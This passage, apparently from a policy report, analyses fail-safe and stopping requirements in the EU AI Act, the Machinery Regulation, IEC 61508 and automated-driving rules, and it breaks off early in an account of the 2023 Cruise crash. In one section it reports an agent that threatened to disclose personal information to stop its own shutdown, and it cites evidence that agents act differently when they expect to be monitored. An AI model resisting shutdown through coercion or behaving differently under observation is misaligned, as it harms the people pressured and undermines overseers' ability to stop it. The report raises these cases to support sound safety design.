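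### AI agents and unforeseen failures

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) interprets the wording more broadly. It studies how the Act applies to AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions towards a goal with little supervision. It counts as redundancy and fail-safe mechanisms backups that take over when a component fails, safeguards that withhold an output when confidence is low, and shutdowns that follow predefined error conditions. This reading covers both stopping and continuing, and the provider presumably chooses between them.

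They consider all three measures too narrow for agents. They describe robustness as stable behaviour across changing conditions, and argue that the Act reduces it to resilience against technical faults. An agent can go wrong without any such fault. When the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, the agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. In a later trial at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console.

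The vending machine example shows the difficulty, although a vending machine is not a high-risk system. Nothing crashed, so no backup would have taken over. A shutdown would have required someone to predict the error and write a rule for it. A rule against selling below cost would have been easy to write and would have caught the cube sales. Such rules are much harder to write for an agent that allocates housing assistance, another of Gardhouse and colleagues' examples, because people can reasonably disagree about which decisions are correct.

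Some failures involve several systems at once. Gardhouse and colleagues cite research finding that pricing algorithms at German petrol stations raised margins by colluding with each other. Each algorithm may have worked as its owner hoped, and testing any one alone might have found nothing wrong.

Stopping an agent can also be difficult. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment in which an agent in a simulated company read emails revealing that managers planned to shut it down. The agent threatened to disclose unrelated personal information unless they cancelled the shutdown. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite evidence that agents may behave differently when they expect to be monitored. A fail-safe plan should therefore not depend on the agent's cooperation, or on a single person whom the agent could pressure. Monitoring that the agent can recognise may also fail to trigger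 the plan.

The criticism of the Act is fair for the examples it gives, but it may understate the main duty. Article 15(4) requires resilience to errors and inconsistencies in the system's environment, including those arising from interaction with people and other systems, and mentions redundancy only as one option. Gardhouse and colleagues themselves suggest that the duty might extend to failures among several agents. On that reading, the Act covers much of what worries them but gives providers little guidance on what to do about it.

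The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a broader view of what should trigger a fail-safe response. In its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* of 2023, NIST asks organisations to show that a system can fail safely, particularly when operating beyond its knowledge limits. This covers cases in which every component works but the model faces a situation it has not learned to handle, such as when a credit model receives an application from someone in an entirely new occupation. The "predetermined boundaries" in Recital 75 come close to this, but they include only the limits a provider has thought of in advance.

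NIST's wording has no legal force in the EU and doesn't specify whether failing safely means stopping. Applying it also requires that the system, or someone watching it, can tell where the system's knowledge ends, which is difficult with a model that gives confident answers to unfamiliar inputs.

### The case for stopping and the case for availability

One argument for reading "fail-safe plan" as a plan to stop the system relies on the word "or" in Article 15(4), which refers to "backup or fail-safe plans". If both kinds of plan kept the system running, "fail-safe" would add very little to "backup". Reading it as a plan to stop also agrees with recital 75.

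It also protects people against the failure they are least able to notice. A job applicant can tell when a recruitment website is down and try again later, but has no way of knowing that the tool misread their CV. If the shutdown is automatic, as in AESIA's section 4.2, the protection still works when the human overseer is away.

The availability reading relies on the article's text, which treats both kinds of plan as forms of redundancy and requires consistent performance. A provider could hardly claim consistent performance for a recruitment tool that shut down twice a week. Punzi and colleagues' question about uninterrupted operation follows from this. The promotion example adds a practical reason, which is that people can lose out when a decision about them comes late.

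None of these sources makes a further argument for availability, which is that an automatic stop can itself be triggered wrongly. Any trigger that stops a system when it receives unusual input can also stop it by mistake, and someone could set it off deliberately. A person might be able to disable the police tool just by submitting a few hundred strange crime reports. Article 15(5) requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to alter their performance, so a provider that installs an automatic stop must also protect that stop from tampering.

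The two sides seem to have different failures in mind. The availability reading is persuasive when a system goes down, and the stopping reading is persuasive when it gives wrong answers. Withholding individual outputs, which Punzi and colleagues and Gardhouse and colleagues both mention, partly satisfies both readings. A recruitment tool could leave one unusual CV unscored and pass it to a recruiter while still processing the rest.

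This works while unusual cases are rare. If the applicants change so much that the tool declines to score half of them, the recruiters will face almost the same backlog as in a shutdown, and the provider will need a plan for that too.

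## The safe state in functional safety standards and machinery law

Engineers who design machine controls first decide which state of the machine is safe and then work out how to reach it. The hazard determines whether the machine should stop or keep running. These engineers' main reference is IEC 61508, a standard on the functional safety of electrical, electronic and programmable systems that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998.

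IEC 61508 covers a wide range of equipment. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) lists emergency shutdown systems and decision-support tools whose wrong results may affect safety as examples. The paper adds that IEC 61508 is not a harmonised standard in the EU. Following it therefore brings no presumption of conformity, although a manufacturer can use it to support a declaration that a product complies. The standard does not cover the credit model, because it defines "harm" as injury or damage to health, property or the environment.

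### Safety functions and safe states

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, reproduces the main definitions from IEC 61508. It defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and a *safety function* as one "intended to achieve or maintain a safe state" of the equipment for a specific hazardous event. *Fault tolerance in machine safety* (2019), from the German electrical manufacturers' association ZVEI, adapts the standard's wording to define the safe state as the state of a unit when safety is achieved.

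None of these definitions mentions stopping. A pump that cools a chemical reactor keeps the reactor in a safe state by running, and stopping the pump would create the hazard. The definition also ties each safety function to one hazardous event, so a machine can need different safe states for different hazards. Suppose the robot arm is holding a steel plate with an electromagnet when a worker approaches. The arm should stand still to avoid hitting the worker, but the magnet has to stay on, because cutting all the power could drop the plate on the worker's foot.

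According to ZVEI, the safety controls on most factory machines reach the safe state in almost all situations by switching off the energy. The advantage of this "de-energisation principle" is that a power cut also stops the machine. ZVEI adds that designers must not apply the principle where losing energy would itself be dangerous, for example where a clamp would release a tool.

Engineers' definitions of "fail-safe" differ in detail. *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021), a survey of the technical literature, finds that some authors require the system to remain in its safe state until someone resets it, while others count a system as fail-safe even if something outside it brings it to that state. The engineering term is close to the safe interruption described in recital 75 of the AI Act, but the engineering term allows some parts to keep working in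 the safe state.

### Safety integrity levels

A safety function can fail too, so the designer has to decide how reliable it must be. IEC 61508 calls this reliability *safety integrity*. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) quotes the standard's definition, which is the likelihood that a safety-related system performs its safety functions satisfactorily under the stated conditions and within a stated time. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the most demanding.

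Each level has two failure scales. Brown (2000), in *Determination of Safety Requirements for Safety-Related Protection and Control Systems*, explains that the choice between them depends on how often the equipment needs the function. Brown, who worked for the UK's Health and Safety Executive, gives the example of a valve that closes when the pressure in a vessel gets too high. If that happens no more than about once a year, engineers use the probability that the valve fails when needed. If the function has to act more often, or more than twice as often as engineers test it, they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour. PR electronics, a maker of industrial instruments, gives both scales:

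| Level | Probability of failing when needed | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.000001 to 0.00001 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.0000001 to 0.000001 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.00000001 to 0.0000001 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 0.000000001 to 0.00000001 |

For the valve, the designer divides the tolerable frequency of the accident by its frequency without protection. If the vessel would burst once in 10 years without the valve, and the company can accept once in 5,000 years, the valve may fail at most once in every 500 times it is needed, a probability of 0.002, which is in the SIL 2 band. The standard doesn't set the tolerable frequency, which Brown says depends on factors such as the severity of the injury, the number of people exposed and their views.

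People may approach the robot arm dozens of times a day, so its person detector is rated by dangerous failures per hour. At SIL 2, it must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours of continuous operation, or about 114 years.

Brown also explains that engineers may not assume an ordinary control system has dangerous failures less often than once every 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, unless they design it according to IEC 61508. This limit stops a manufacturer from claiming that its control system is so reliable that the safety system hardly needs to work. A company that lets a neural network steer a machine can't avoid the limit by reporting excellent test scores.

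The bands in the table cover only dangerous failures, so a safety function that unnecessarily stops the machine ten times a day can still qualify for SIL 3.

### Reacting before the hazard develops

A reliable safety function is useless if it acts too late. IEC 61508 defines the *process safety time* as the time between a failure in the equipment or its control system and the hazardous event that would follow if the safety function did nothing. The basic rule is:

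detection time + reaction time < process safety time

Suppose a fault sends the robot arm towards a worker half a metre away at one metre per second. The arm would reach the worker in half a second, which is the process safety time. If the controls take 0.2 seconds to detect the fault and the arm takes another 0.2 seconds to stop, it stops with 0.1 seconds to spare. If the controls detect the fault with a self-test that runs only once a second, the arm may hit the worker before the next test, even if the test works perfectly.

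Brown explains that the standard requires diagnostic tests to meet this deadline when a continuous or frequently used safety function has only one *channel*, meaning one set of parts that can perform it. With two channels, one can still act while the other has an undetected fault.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI systems, takes a similar approach to fail-safe plans. Developers have to record the errors or thresholds that trigger the plan, the longest permissible delay before it takes effect, the state the system should reach and, where applicable, how reliably it reaches that state. Unlike the AI Act, the catalogue also covers the maximum damage that may be acceptable during the transition. For example, a heavy arm needs some distance to stop and may damage a workpiece on the way.

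The timing rule also explains why silent failures are hard to handle. Model drift, for example, can take weeks or months to detect. Better brakes can't compensate for that delay, so the designer has to add a separate check that detects drift sooner or keep the model away from hazards that develop quickly.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three categories of stop:

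- In a category 0 stop, the controls cut the power to the motors at once.
- In a category 1 stop, the machine brakes under power, and the controls cut the power when it is standing still.
- In a category 2 stop, the machine brakes under power and the power stays on.

ZVEI calls an immediate loss of drive power an uncontrolled stop and the most elementary reaction to a failure. It needs very little to work, but a heavy arm may coast or sag. A category 1 stop can be gentler and sometimes shorter. A category 2 stop suits an arm that must hold a load in position, but it is safe only while the power supply and motor controls keep working. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

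The choice is harder if the software that controls the braking is faulty, because a category 1 stop would then rely on that software. Designers can deal with this by using a separate controller for the braking and adding a timer that cuts the power after, say, half a second, whether or not the arm has stopped.

### Voting between channels

A designer worried about missed dangers can add a second channel. Because the two channels may disagree, the designer also has to decide whether the system halts when either one detects a danger or only when both do.

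Suppose a machine has two channels, either of which can stop it. Each misses a real danger with probability 0.01 and raises a false alarm with probability 0.01, and their errors are independent. The probability that both miss a danger is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, and the probability that at least one raises a false alarm is 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. Compared with a single channel, this design misses a hundredth as many dangers but stops the machine needlessly almost twice as often.

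If both channels must agree before the machine stops, false stops become very rare, but the machine misses nearly twice as many dangers as with a single channel.

With three channels and a majority vote, the machine misses a danger only if at least two channels miss it. The probability of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.0003, and the same calculation applies to false stops. Three channels therefore make both kinds of error less likely than a single channel does, but they require more equipment.

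| Arrangement | Missed dangers | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Either of two can stop the machine | 0.0001 | 0.0199 |
| Both of two must agree | 0.0199 | 0.0001 |
| Two out of three must agree | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

The second row is the natural choice for a machine that is safe when it stands still, since a false stop only wastes time. Where stopping is unsafe, a false stop counts as a dangerous failure, just like a missed danger, and a designer would need a strong reason to leave out the third channel.

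False stops can do some harm even in a factory. ZVEI observes that companies often blame safety equipment for unwanted downtime, which gives people a reason to tamper with it. If a light barrier stops the line every hour, someone may tape over its sensor, leaving workers unprotected. Safety integrity levels don't account for false stops. The *PDS Method Handbook 2010 Edition* (2009), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes a method that calculates lost production alongside the unavailability of the safety system, so that engineers can see both.

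Conventionally, a two-channel safety system also stops the machine as soon as it detects a fault. ZVEI proposes letting the machine run on for a limited time, for instance to finish a machining step, if the designer has already classed the fault as tolerable. It compares this to driving slowly on a run-flat tyre to the nearest garage. The time has to be short because, with one of the two channels out of action, the probability of missing a danger rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. ZVEI rules the idea out for single-channel systems. In 2019, no standard described it.

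### Common causes and copies of a model

The figures in the table depend on the assumption that errors in the channels are independent, which is rarely quite true. Two cameras on the same wall are exposed to the same dust, share a power supply, and may have been installed with the same mistakes.

Suppose each of two channels misses a danger with probability 0.01, and 10% of those misses have a common cause that disables both channels. The probability of a common miss is then 0.001, and each channel has a 0.009 probability of an independent miss. If either channel can stop the machine, the system misses a danger with probability 0.001 + 0.009², or about 0.0011. That is about eleven times the 0.0001 for fully independent channels, although 90% of each channel's misses are still independent. Even a hundred channels, any one of which could stop the machine, would only reduce the probability to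 about 0.001, because the common cause would disable them all.

The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), a set of training slides from an industry group, shows the same effect in a realistic design. Any two of three pressure sensors can trigger a shutdown, and either of two valves can shut off the flow. The calculation assumes that 10% of sensor and valve failures have a common cause. The whole system then has about a 0.0013 probability of failing when needed, which is within SIL 2. The valves account for most of that probability, and common causes account for about nine-tenths of the valves' share under the formula in the slides.

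The Association's slides then make the example's assumptions less favourable. They raise the sensors' common-cause share from 10% to 15%, because IEC 61508 requires a larger share for two-out-of-three voting than for a simple pair. This has little effect on the result. The result changes much more when the calculation allows for periodic tests that miss some hidden faults, such as a leak inside a valve. The system then reduces the risk by a factor of about 295 instead of 717.

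These calculations work for random hardware failures, such as parts wearing out, which happen at unpredictable times but at fairly predictable rates. IEC 61508 separates these from *systematic failures*, which have a definite cause and disappear only when someone changes the design, manufacturing process or operating procedures. The IEC (1997) explained in a draft of the standard's definitions that engineers can't accurately quantify systematic failures statistically because they can't easily predict the events that lead to them.

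A trained model's mistakes are systematic in this sense. If the person detector misses a worker crouching in dark overalls, the cause lies in its training data or design, and an identical copy has the same flaw. The share of misses common to both copies is therefore close to 100%. If it were 99%, adding the second copy would reduce the probability of a miss from 0.01 to about 0.0099.

Separate cameras help a little more, because the worker may be easier to see from another angle. A different kind of sensor, such as a laser scanner, helps more still. The scanner measures distance and does not need to recognise a person, so dark overalls are less likely to make both channels fail, although very dark material can also reflect a laser poorly. Engineers call the use of different means to perform the same function *diversity*. Two models with different designs are more diverse than two copies of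 one model, but if developers trained both on the same pictures, those pictures may include too few crouching workers.

### How the standards treat AI

IEC 61508 is older than modern machine learning and mentions AI only in passing. In the 2010 edition, a table of software design techniques lists the use of AI to correct faults. The standard makes no recommendation for or against this technique at SIL 1 and advises against it from SIL 2 upwards, though a developer who justifies an exception can still comply. The entry covers only programs that work out for themselves how to respond to a fault, not models that recognise people in camera images. Even so, the advice fits the standard's general preference for behaviour that engineers can predict.

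The larger obstacle is that the standard expects engineers to specify what the software must do, write it, and check it against the specification. Nobody can fully specify what a person looks like to a camera, which is why developers use machine learning to recognize people. TR 5469 lists the lack of a prior specification among the problems of verifying AI.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 gives developers guidance on functional safety and AI. It describes three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function guards, and as a tool for designing safety functions. It sorts AI technology into classes according to how far existing safety standards can apply, and compares the risk of each class at different levels of use. If a model captures a known scientific relationship, its developers may be able to show that it meets the existing standards. This is hard when there is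 no scientific account of what the model has learned, so TR 5469 suggests a different procedure for such models, which examines the stages of building and running an AI system.

TR 5469 also warns about models that continue to learn. Each update can move the model away from the behaviour that engineers tested, and learning mostly from frequent cases can make it worse at handling rare but critical ones. For example, a robot arm that keeps learning during ordinary shifts might become worse at responding when somebody falls over.

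A technical report contains information but no requirements, so a manufacturer can't claim to comply with it. Its successor, a three-part technical specification called TS 22440, may change that. ISO/IEC registered the first part, "Requirements", in May 2024. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part as guidance on the same uses of AI. The third part, which contains examples, was only a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so manufacturers still lack a finished set.

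Neither document changes IEC 61508's order of preference for reducing risk. Designers should first make the equipment inherently safe if they can, then add guards and protective devices, and rely on warnings to users last. TR 5469 covers AI only in the second of these steps. For the robot arm, a motor too weak to injure anyone would be better than any person detector, if it could still do the job.

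### Simple monitors that override the model

Two of the design measures in TR 5469 put a simple device in charge of a complicated one, so that designers don't have to trust the model. One is a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits. The other is a mechanism that detects problems and switches to an alternative.

Suppose a learned model plans how a robot arm picks mixed parts out of a bin. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and a short conventional program compares it with a fixed table. If nobody is within two metres, the arm may move at full speed. If the nearest person is between half a metre and two metres away, the program limits the arm to a very low speed. If anyone is closer than that, it cuts the power. The program controls the motor, so these limits apply whatever speed the model outputs.

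This arrangement makes the safety case much easier to build. The program has one input and three possible responses, so engineers can specify and test it with ordinary methods. If the model chooses the wrong part or plans an absurd route, nobody gets hurt. Developers can also retrain the model without repeating all the safety work, as long as the limits and the physical machine stay the same.

The quality of the model still matters when there is a monitor. If the model sent the arm towards a person only once in 11 years, engineers could treat the monitor as a function that rarely has to act. If the model does so every week, the hourly scale applies to the monitor, and nearly all the protection depends on it. Brown notes that a risk reduction factor is of limited value in that case, and that the tolerable accident rate directly determines how often the monitor may fail.

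The monitor also has to be independent of the model. If it measured distances with the model's own camera, it would miss any worker the model missed. It also needs a safe state to switch to. The arm has one, but an aircraft in flight does not. Road vehicles have the same problem at speed, and their standards deal with it separately.

The main limitation is that someone must be able to write down what is unsafe. That is possible for limits on distance, speed, temperature or dose. It is much harder for a police tool that marks a truthful report as false, because no measurement available at the time shows the mistake. A monitor could stop the tool if it suddenly marked half of all reports as false, but couldn't protect an individual victim.

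A company can also combine the approaches by using a model to improve availability and the monitor to provide safety. The model might recognise a person early and slow the arm gradually, so that the scanner rarely has to cut the power. If the model misses someone, the scanner stops the arm abruptly. This seems the most sensible role for machine learning near people at present, because the model's errors then slow production instead of causing injuries. The manufacturer does have to keep the scanner even after the model has worked well for a few years.

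### The Machinery Regulation on control and stopping

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, makes much of this engineering practice compulsory. Annex III contains its requirements for control systems and stops. Hardware faults, faults or errors in the control system's logic, foreseeable human mistakes during operation and foreseeable malicious attacks must not lead to a hazardous situation. These clauses specify the result and leave the method to the manufacturer, whereas the AI Act requires systems to be "as resilient as possible".

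Annex III defines its own stops, which roughly match the stop categories in IEC 60204-1. In a normal stop, the machine comes safely to a complete standstill and the controls then cut the energy to the moving parts. If the work requires the energy to stay on, the manufacturer may provide an operational stop, but the controls must monitor and maintain the stopped condition. The stop control takes priority over the start controls.

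An emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks". Where necessary, it must also trigger or allow protective movements. If the arm has pinned a worker's hand, for example, a stop that simply froze the arm would prolong the injury, so the manufacturer might have the arm back away slightly or let someone push it aside. Annex III also exempts a machine from having an emergency stop where the device would not reduce the risk. The AI Act's rule on stop buttons has no such explicit exception.

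The Regulation treats emergency stops as a "backup" to other safeguards and forbids manufacturers from using them as a substitute. A backup in this sense halts the machine, whereas a backup plan in the AI Act usually keeps a function running.

The rules on lost power and lost network connections also matter for AI, because a machine may depend on a model on a remote server. If the connection fails, the machine must not start unexpectedly or drop what it is holding, and it must still be able to stop. Its protective devices must either remain fully effective or give a stop command. A manufacturer could therefore run a robot arm's route planner on a remote server, but if the person detector ran there too, the arm would have to stop whenever the connection failed.

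That last rule is a classic fail-safe requirement, and it works well for failures that the controls can detect. A detector that runs normally but misses a crouching worker sends no stop command. The general ban on hazardous errors in control logic should still cover this case, although it provides no method for preventing every such error in a learned model.

### Machines with self-evolving behaviour

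Annex III has extra requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that operate with some autonomy. These machines must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times to maintain their inherent safety. Software-based safety systems must also record data on their safety-related decisions, and the manufacturer must provide for keeping the data for a year so that it can demonstrate compliance if an authority asks.

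Under another clause, the manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. A robot arm that learns to pick parts faster may therefore change its route, but if the risk assessment requires it to stay half a metre from workers, it may not reduce that distance.

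Together, these rules come close to requiring the monitor design. They allow the system's behaviour to change within a fixed boundary, which something other than the learning process must enforce. They don't prescribe a separate device, but a manufacturer who relied on the model to stay within its limits would find it hard to show compliance.

The meaning of "self-evolving" is less clear. It plainly covers a machine that keeps learning in the factory, but it is debatable whether it also covers the many models in machines that learned their behaviour from data and do not change after sale. This matters because the European Parliament's summary of the Regulation lists machine-learning safety components with self-evolving behaviour, and machines that contain them, among the few categories that always need a third-party assessment. A narrow reading would exclude a person detector that no longer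 learns, even though its mistakes could injure someone just as badly.

### The move to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I

The European Union's 2026 amendments move machinery to Section B, and so out of the AI Act's direct reach. The recitals justify this on the grounds that the Act and the Machinery Regulation might overlap and that machinery has a specific nature. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by EUROGIP, a French body that deals with occupational risks, says that as a result a manufacturer will not, in principle, need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

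The Commission will add the replacement requirements to Annex III by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the Parliament or the Council can block. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's product requirements for high-risk systems, including those on robustness and human oversight, as well as its rules on quality management, log-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The level of protection must be consistent with the AI Act.

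The Commission has to reflect Article 15, where fail-safe plans are optional and undefined, in an annex that already contains detailed and binding rules on stopping machines. If it copies the sentence on "backup or fail-safe plans" word for word, manufacturers will have two sets of terms for the same machine. It would be clearer to keep the existing rules on stops and add missing requirements, such as a duty to detect when a model is operating outside the conditions it was trained for.

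The list omits some of the AI Act's duties, including the deployer's duty under Article 26 to suspend a risky system. The Commission does not have to reflect that duty, and Article 26 no longer applies directly to AI in machinery. If a factory owner begins to distrust the arm's person detector, any duty to switch it off will therefore have to come from workplace safety law.

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the move because AI increasingly performs functions that mechanical safeguards or human judgement once covered, and workers can be killed or seriously injured when it fails. The warning is fair, but the change need not weaken protection. The Machinery Regulation is already more precise than the AI Act about how a machine must stop, and engineers who know machines will presumably find it easier to apply.

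The greater risk is that the Commission will be late. Its deadline of 2 August 2028 matches the AI Act's date for AI in regulated products, so there would be no gap if it acted on time. The Parliament and the Council have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend this by another two, so the Commission has to finish some months before the deadline. If it is late, manufacturers will still have to follow the Regulation's existing rules on control systems and stops, but the AI Act's requirements will not automatically take effect in the meantime.

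Until harmonised standards on AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, the amendments let a manufacturer follow the ones written for the AI Act and receive the same presumption of conformity. A general standard on AI robustness could thus serve as evidence that the robot arm complies with machinery law, even if the standard doesn't cover what happens to a steel plate when the magnet loses power.

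## Reduced operation and handover to a person where stopping is dangerous

A robot arm that loses its person detector can stand still, but stopping immediately is more dangerous for a car that loses its cameras in the middle lane of a motorway, because the traffic behind it is still moving at up to 130 km/h. The car has to keep driving for at least a few seconds with whatever still works, and then either stop somewhere or give control to a person. Vehicle regulators have spent about a decade writing rules for this problem, so automated driving is a useful example of what a fallback needs when a system can't reach a safe state immediately.

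As with machinery, the AI Act's requirements reach cars only indirectly, in this case through vehicle approval law.

### What a minimal risk condition is

When an automated car can't finish its trip, engineers expect it to perform a *minimal risk manoeuvre* that ends in a *minimal risk condition*. The second term comes from J3016, a classification of driving automation by the engineering society SAE International. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes it as where the vehicle stops and what it does while stopped when the trip can't or shouldn't continue.

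A "minimal risk condition" is not always one in which risk is minimised. In January 2020, the British standards body, BSI, defined it as a condition in which the likelihood of a collision is minimised. The June version of BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. The European Commission's rules for driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), use almost the same words. A car stopped in a live motorway lane with its hazard lights on could satisfy both the June and EU definitions.

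In a safe state, the hazard is absent or the risk is acceptable. Kröger and Brettin (2026) stress in *Automated vehicles* that a minimal risk condition is only the least risky state available at the time, and that the remaining risk may be too high to accept. If a car's steering fails in the fast lane, braking to a halt there may be the best option left and still be dangerous.

Some texts do not distinguish a minimal risk condition from a safe state. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) treats the minimal risk condition as J3016's version of the safe state, and the EU regulation defines the manoeuvre as stopping "in a safe condition (i.e. minimal risk conditions)". The difference matters once the car has stopped, because the fallback is complete if the car is in a safe state, but someone still has to move it if it is only in the least dangerous place available.

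### How long a car can run on its backup

ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for road vehicles, adapted from IEC 61508. Its *fault-tolerant time interval* corresponds to the process safety time, the time within which the controls must detect a fault and react.

Suppose the main power supply to a car's steering fails in a bend, and the car would leave its lane half a second later. The controls have to connect a second supply within that half second. The car is then still moving, with no spare supply. ISO 26262 calls this *emergency operation*, a mode that keeps the car safe after the reaction to a fault until it reaches a safe state. The manufacturer has to specify how long this mode can last without unreasonable risk.

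If the second supply fails once in 10,000 hours on average, the probability that it fails during a 20-second stop is about 0.0000006. During a half-hour drive home it is 0.00005, 90 times as high. Reduced operation therefore needs a time limit even if the car seems to be driving normally.

*Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* explains that most elements of the driving system need redundancy, so that no single fault can prevent the car from reaching its minimal risk condition. ISO 26262 normally allows a lower integrity level for a part if a driver could control the consequences of its failure, for example by braking when the cruise control malfunctions. That allowance no longer applies when nobody is watching the road, so even conventional parts taken from older models need a new analysis.

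*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) observes that ISO 26262 implicitly assumes a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. This assumption overlooks hazards that arise without any malfunction, which matter for machine learning. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers such hazards, for example a camera system mistaking a white lorry for the sky.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends both standards to AI components. It covers insufficient outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware errors. Developers have to derive safety requirements for the AI component and manage its training and test data as part of the safety work. They also have to use evidence to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, and keep checking that argument once the cars are on the road.

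This fills a gap, but the timing rule doesn't help when a failure goes undetected. If a model overlooks a pedestrian, emergency operation begins only if a different sensor or check produces a conflicting result.

### The driver as backup in UN Regulation 157

UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that drive a car on motorway-type roads while the person in the driver's seat does something else. UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, hosts an international forum on vehicle rules. The regulation took effect in January 2021 with a speed limit of 60 km/h. Amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h and added provisions on lane changes, according to *UN R157* (2022), an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

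When the system detects a failure or approaches something it can't handle, such as the end of the motorway, it issues a *transition demand*, a request for the driver to take over. UNECE requires it to also suspend whatever the driver was watching on the car's own screens. If the driver doesn't respond, the system must escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the system begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, turning on the hazard lights and bringing the car to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It must wait at least ten seconds after the request before beginning the manoeuvre, except after a severe failure, when it may begin immediately.

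At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in the ten seconds after a takeover request. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² then takes another nine seconds and 160 metres. The system therefore has to keep steering and monitoring the road for about 19 seconds, over more than half a kilometre. A driver who is allowed to look away can serve as a backup only because the system can drive without one for that long.

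The driver is also least certain to get the full ten seconds in an emergency, when they matter most. A car can request a handover early if it is approaching the end of the motorway, but if its steering is failing, it may have to stop at once, while the driver is still looking up from a film.

China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 sets the same order of events. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it requires a minimal risk manoeuvre if the person fails to take over, and applies to new vehicle types from July 2027.

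### Cars with no driver to ask

Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles that serve a fixed area or route. The EU has allowed them on the market since 2022 under a small-series scheme. According to the European Commission (2026), the scheme is limited to 1,500 registrations of each vehicle type a year.

The response that the regulation requires depends on how serious the failure is. If a fault doesn't significantly compromise the driving system, the car has to respond safely but may carry on, for instance with a lower top speed. The car has to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if a failure prevents the system from driving, or if the system reaches the edge of its *operational design domain*, the conditions for which the manufacturer designed it, such as daylight, dry roads or a particular district. If the brakes or steering are damaged, the car has to adapt the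 manoeuvre to what they can still do.

The car must stop "in the safest possible place", given the traffic and the road. It may leave only when its own self-checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone. A remote operator may not drive the car, but may ask it to move to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h. At that speed, it takes a minute to cover 100 metres, which is more of a problem on a motorway than in a side street.

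Kröger and Brettin examined what happens after an automated vehicle stops, which they found the rules barely address. They listed nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, from flash ice to a lost radio link, and worked through five of them in brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts. If a car stops in a motorway lane, the remote operator might want to move it to the hard shoulder, but the connection could drop halfway, or the fault could make the car swerve into the next lane. Moving the car and leaving it where it is may both be unacceptable.

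The exercise was small and its risk levels are illustrative, so it can't show how often operators would face such a choice. But it does lead to a sensible design rule. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car perhaps shouldn't drive at all where its only fallback would leave it in an unacceptable place. A manufacturer that followed this rule would probably have to exclude some long tunnels and bridges without a hard shoulder, even if the car could handle them well.

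### The 2026 UN rules

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, as UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two parallel texts, one of which is a global technical regulation. Each participating country decides how much of such a regulation to put into national law, according to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator.

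The other text, UN Regulation No. 185, would let countries recognise each other's approvals, but it isn't formally adopted yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, it will take effect, at the earliest at the end of January 2027.

Late amendments replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in parts of both new texts (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The new term is more accurate, because nobody can show that a car on the hard shoulder is at the lowest possible risk.

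GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on the minimal risk condition. Under that guidance, the requirements specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. The car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, but it might be in its lane, on the shoulder, past the next exit or in a parking space.

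The reporting rules are similarly vague about location. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on those rules, notes that manufacturers must report a failure to reach the condition, but not a stop that reaches it in an unsafe place. The regulation doesn't define an unsafe place. An authority that counted only reported failures could therefore miss the stops that cause the most trouble, unless they led to a crash or were reported under another heading.

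### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her underneath it, dragging her about six metres.

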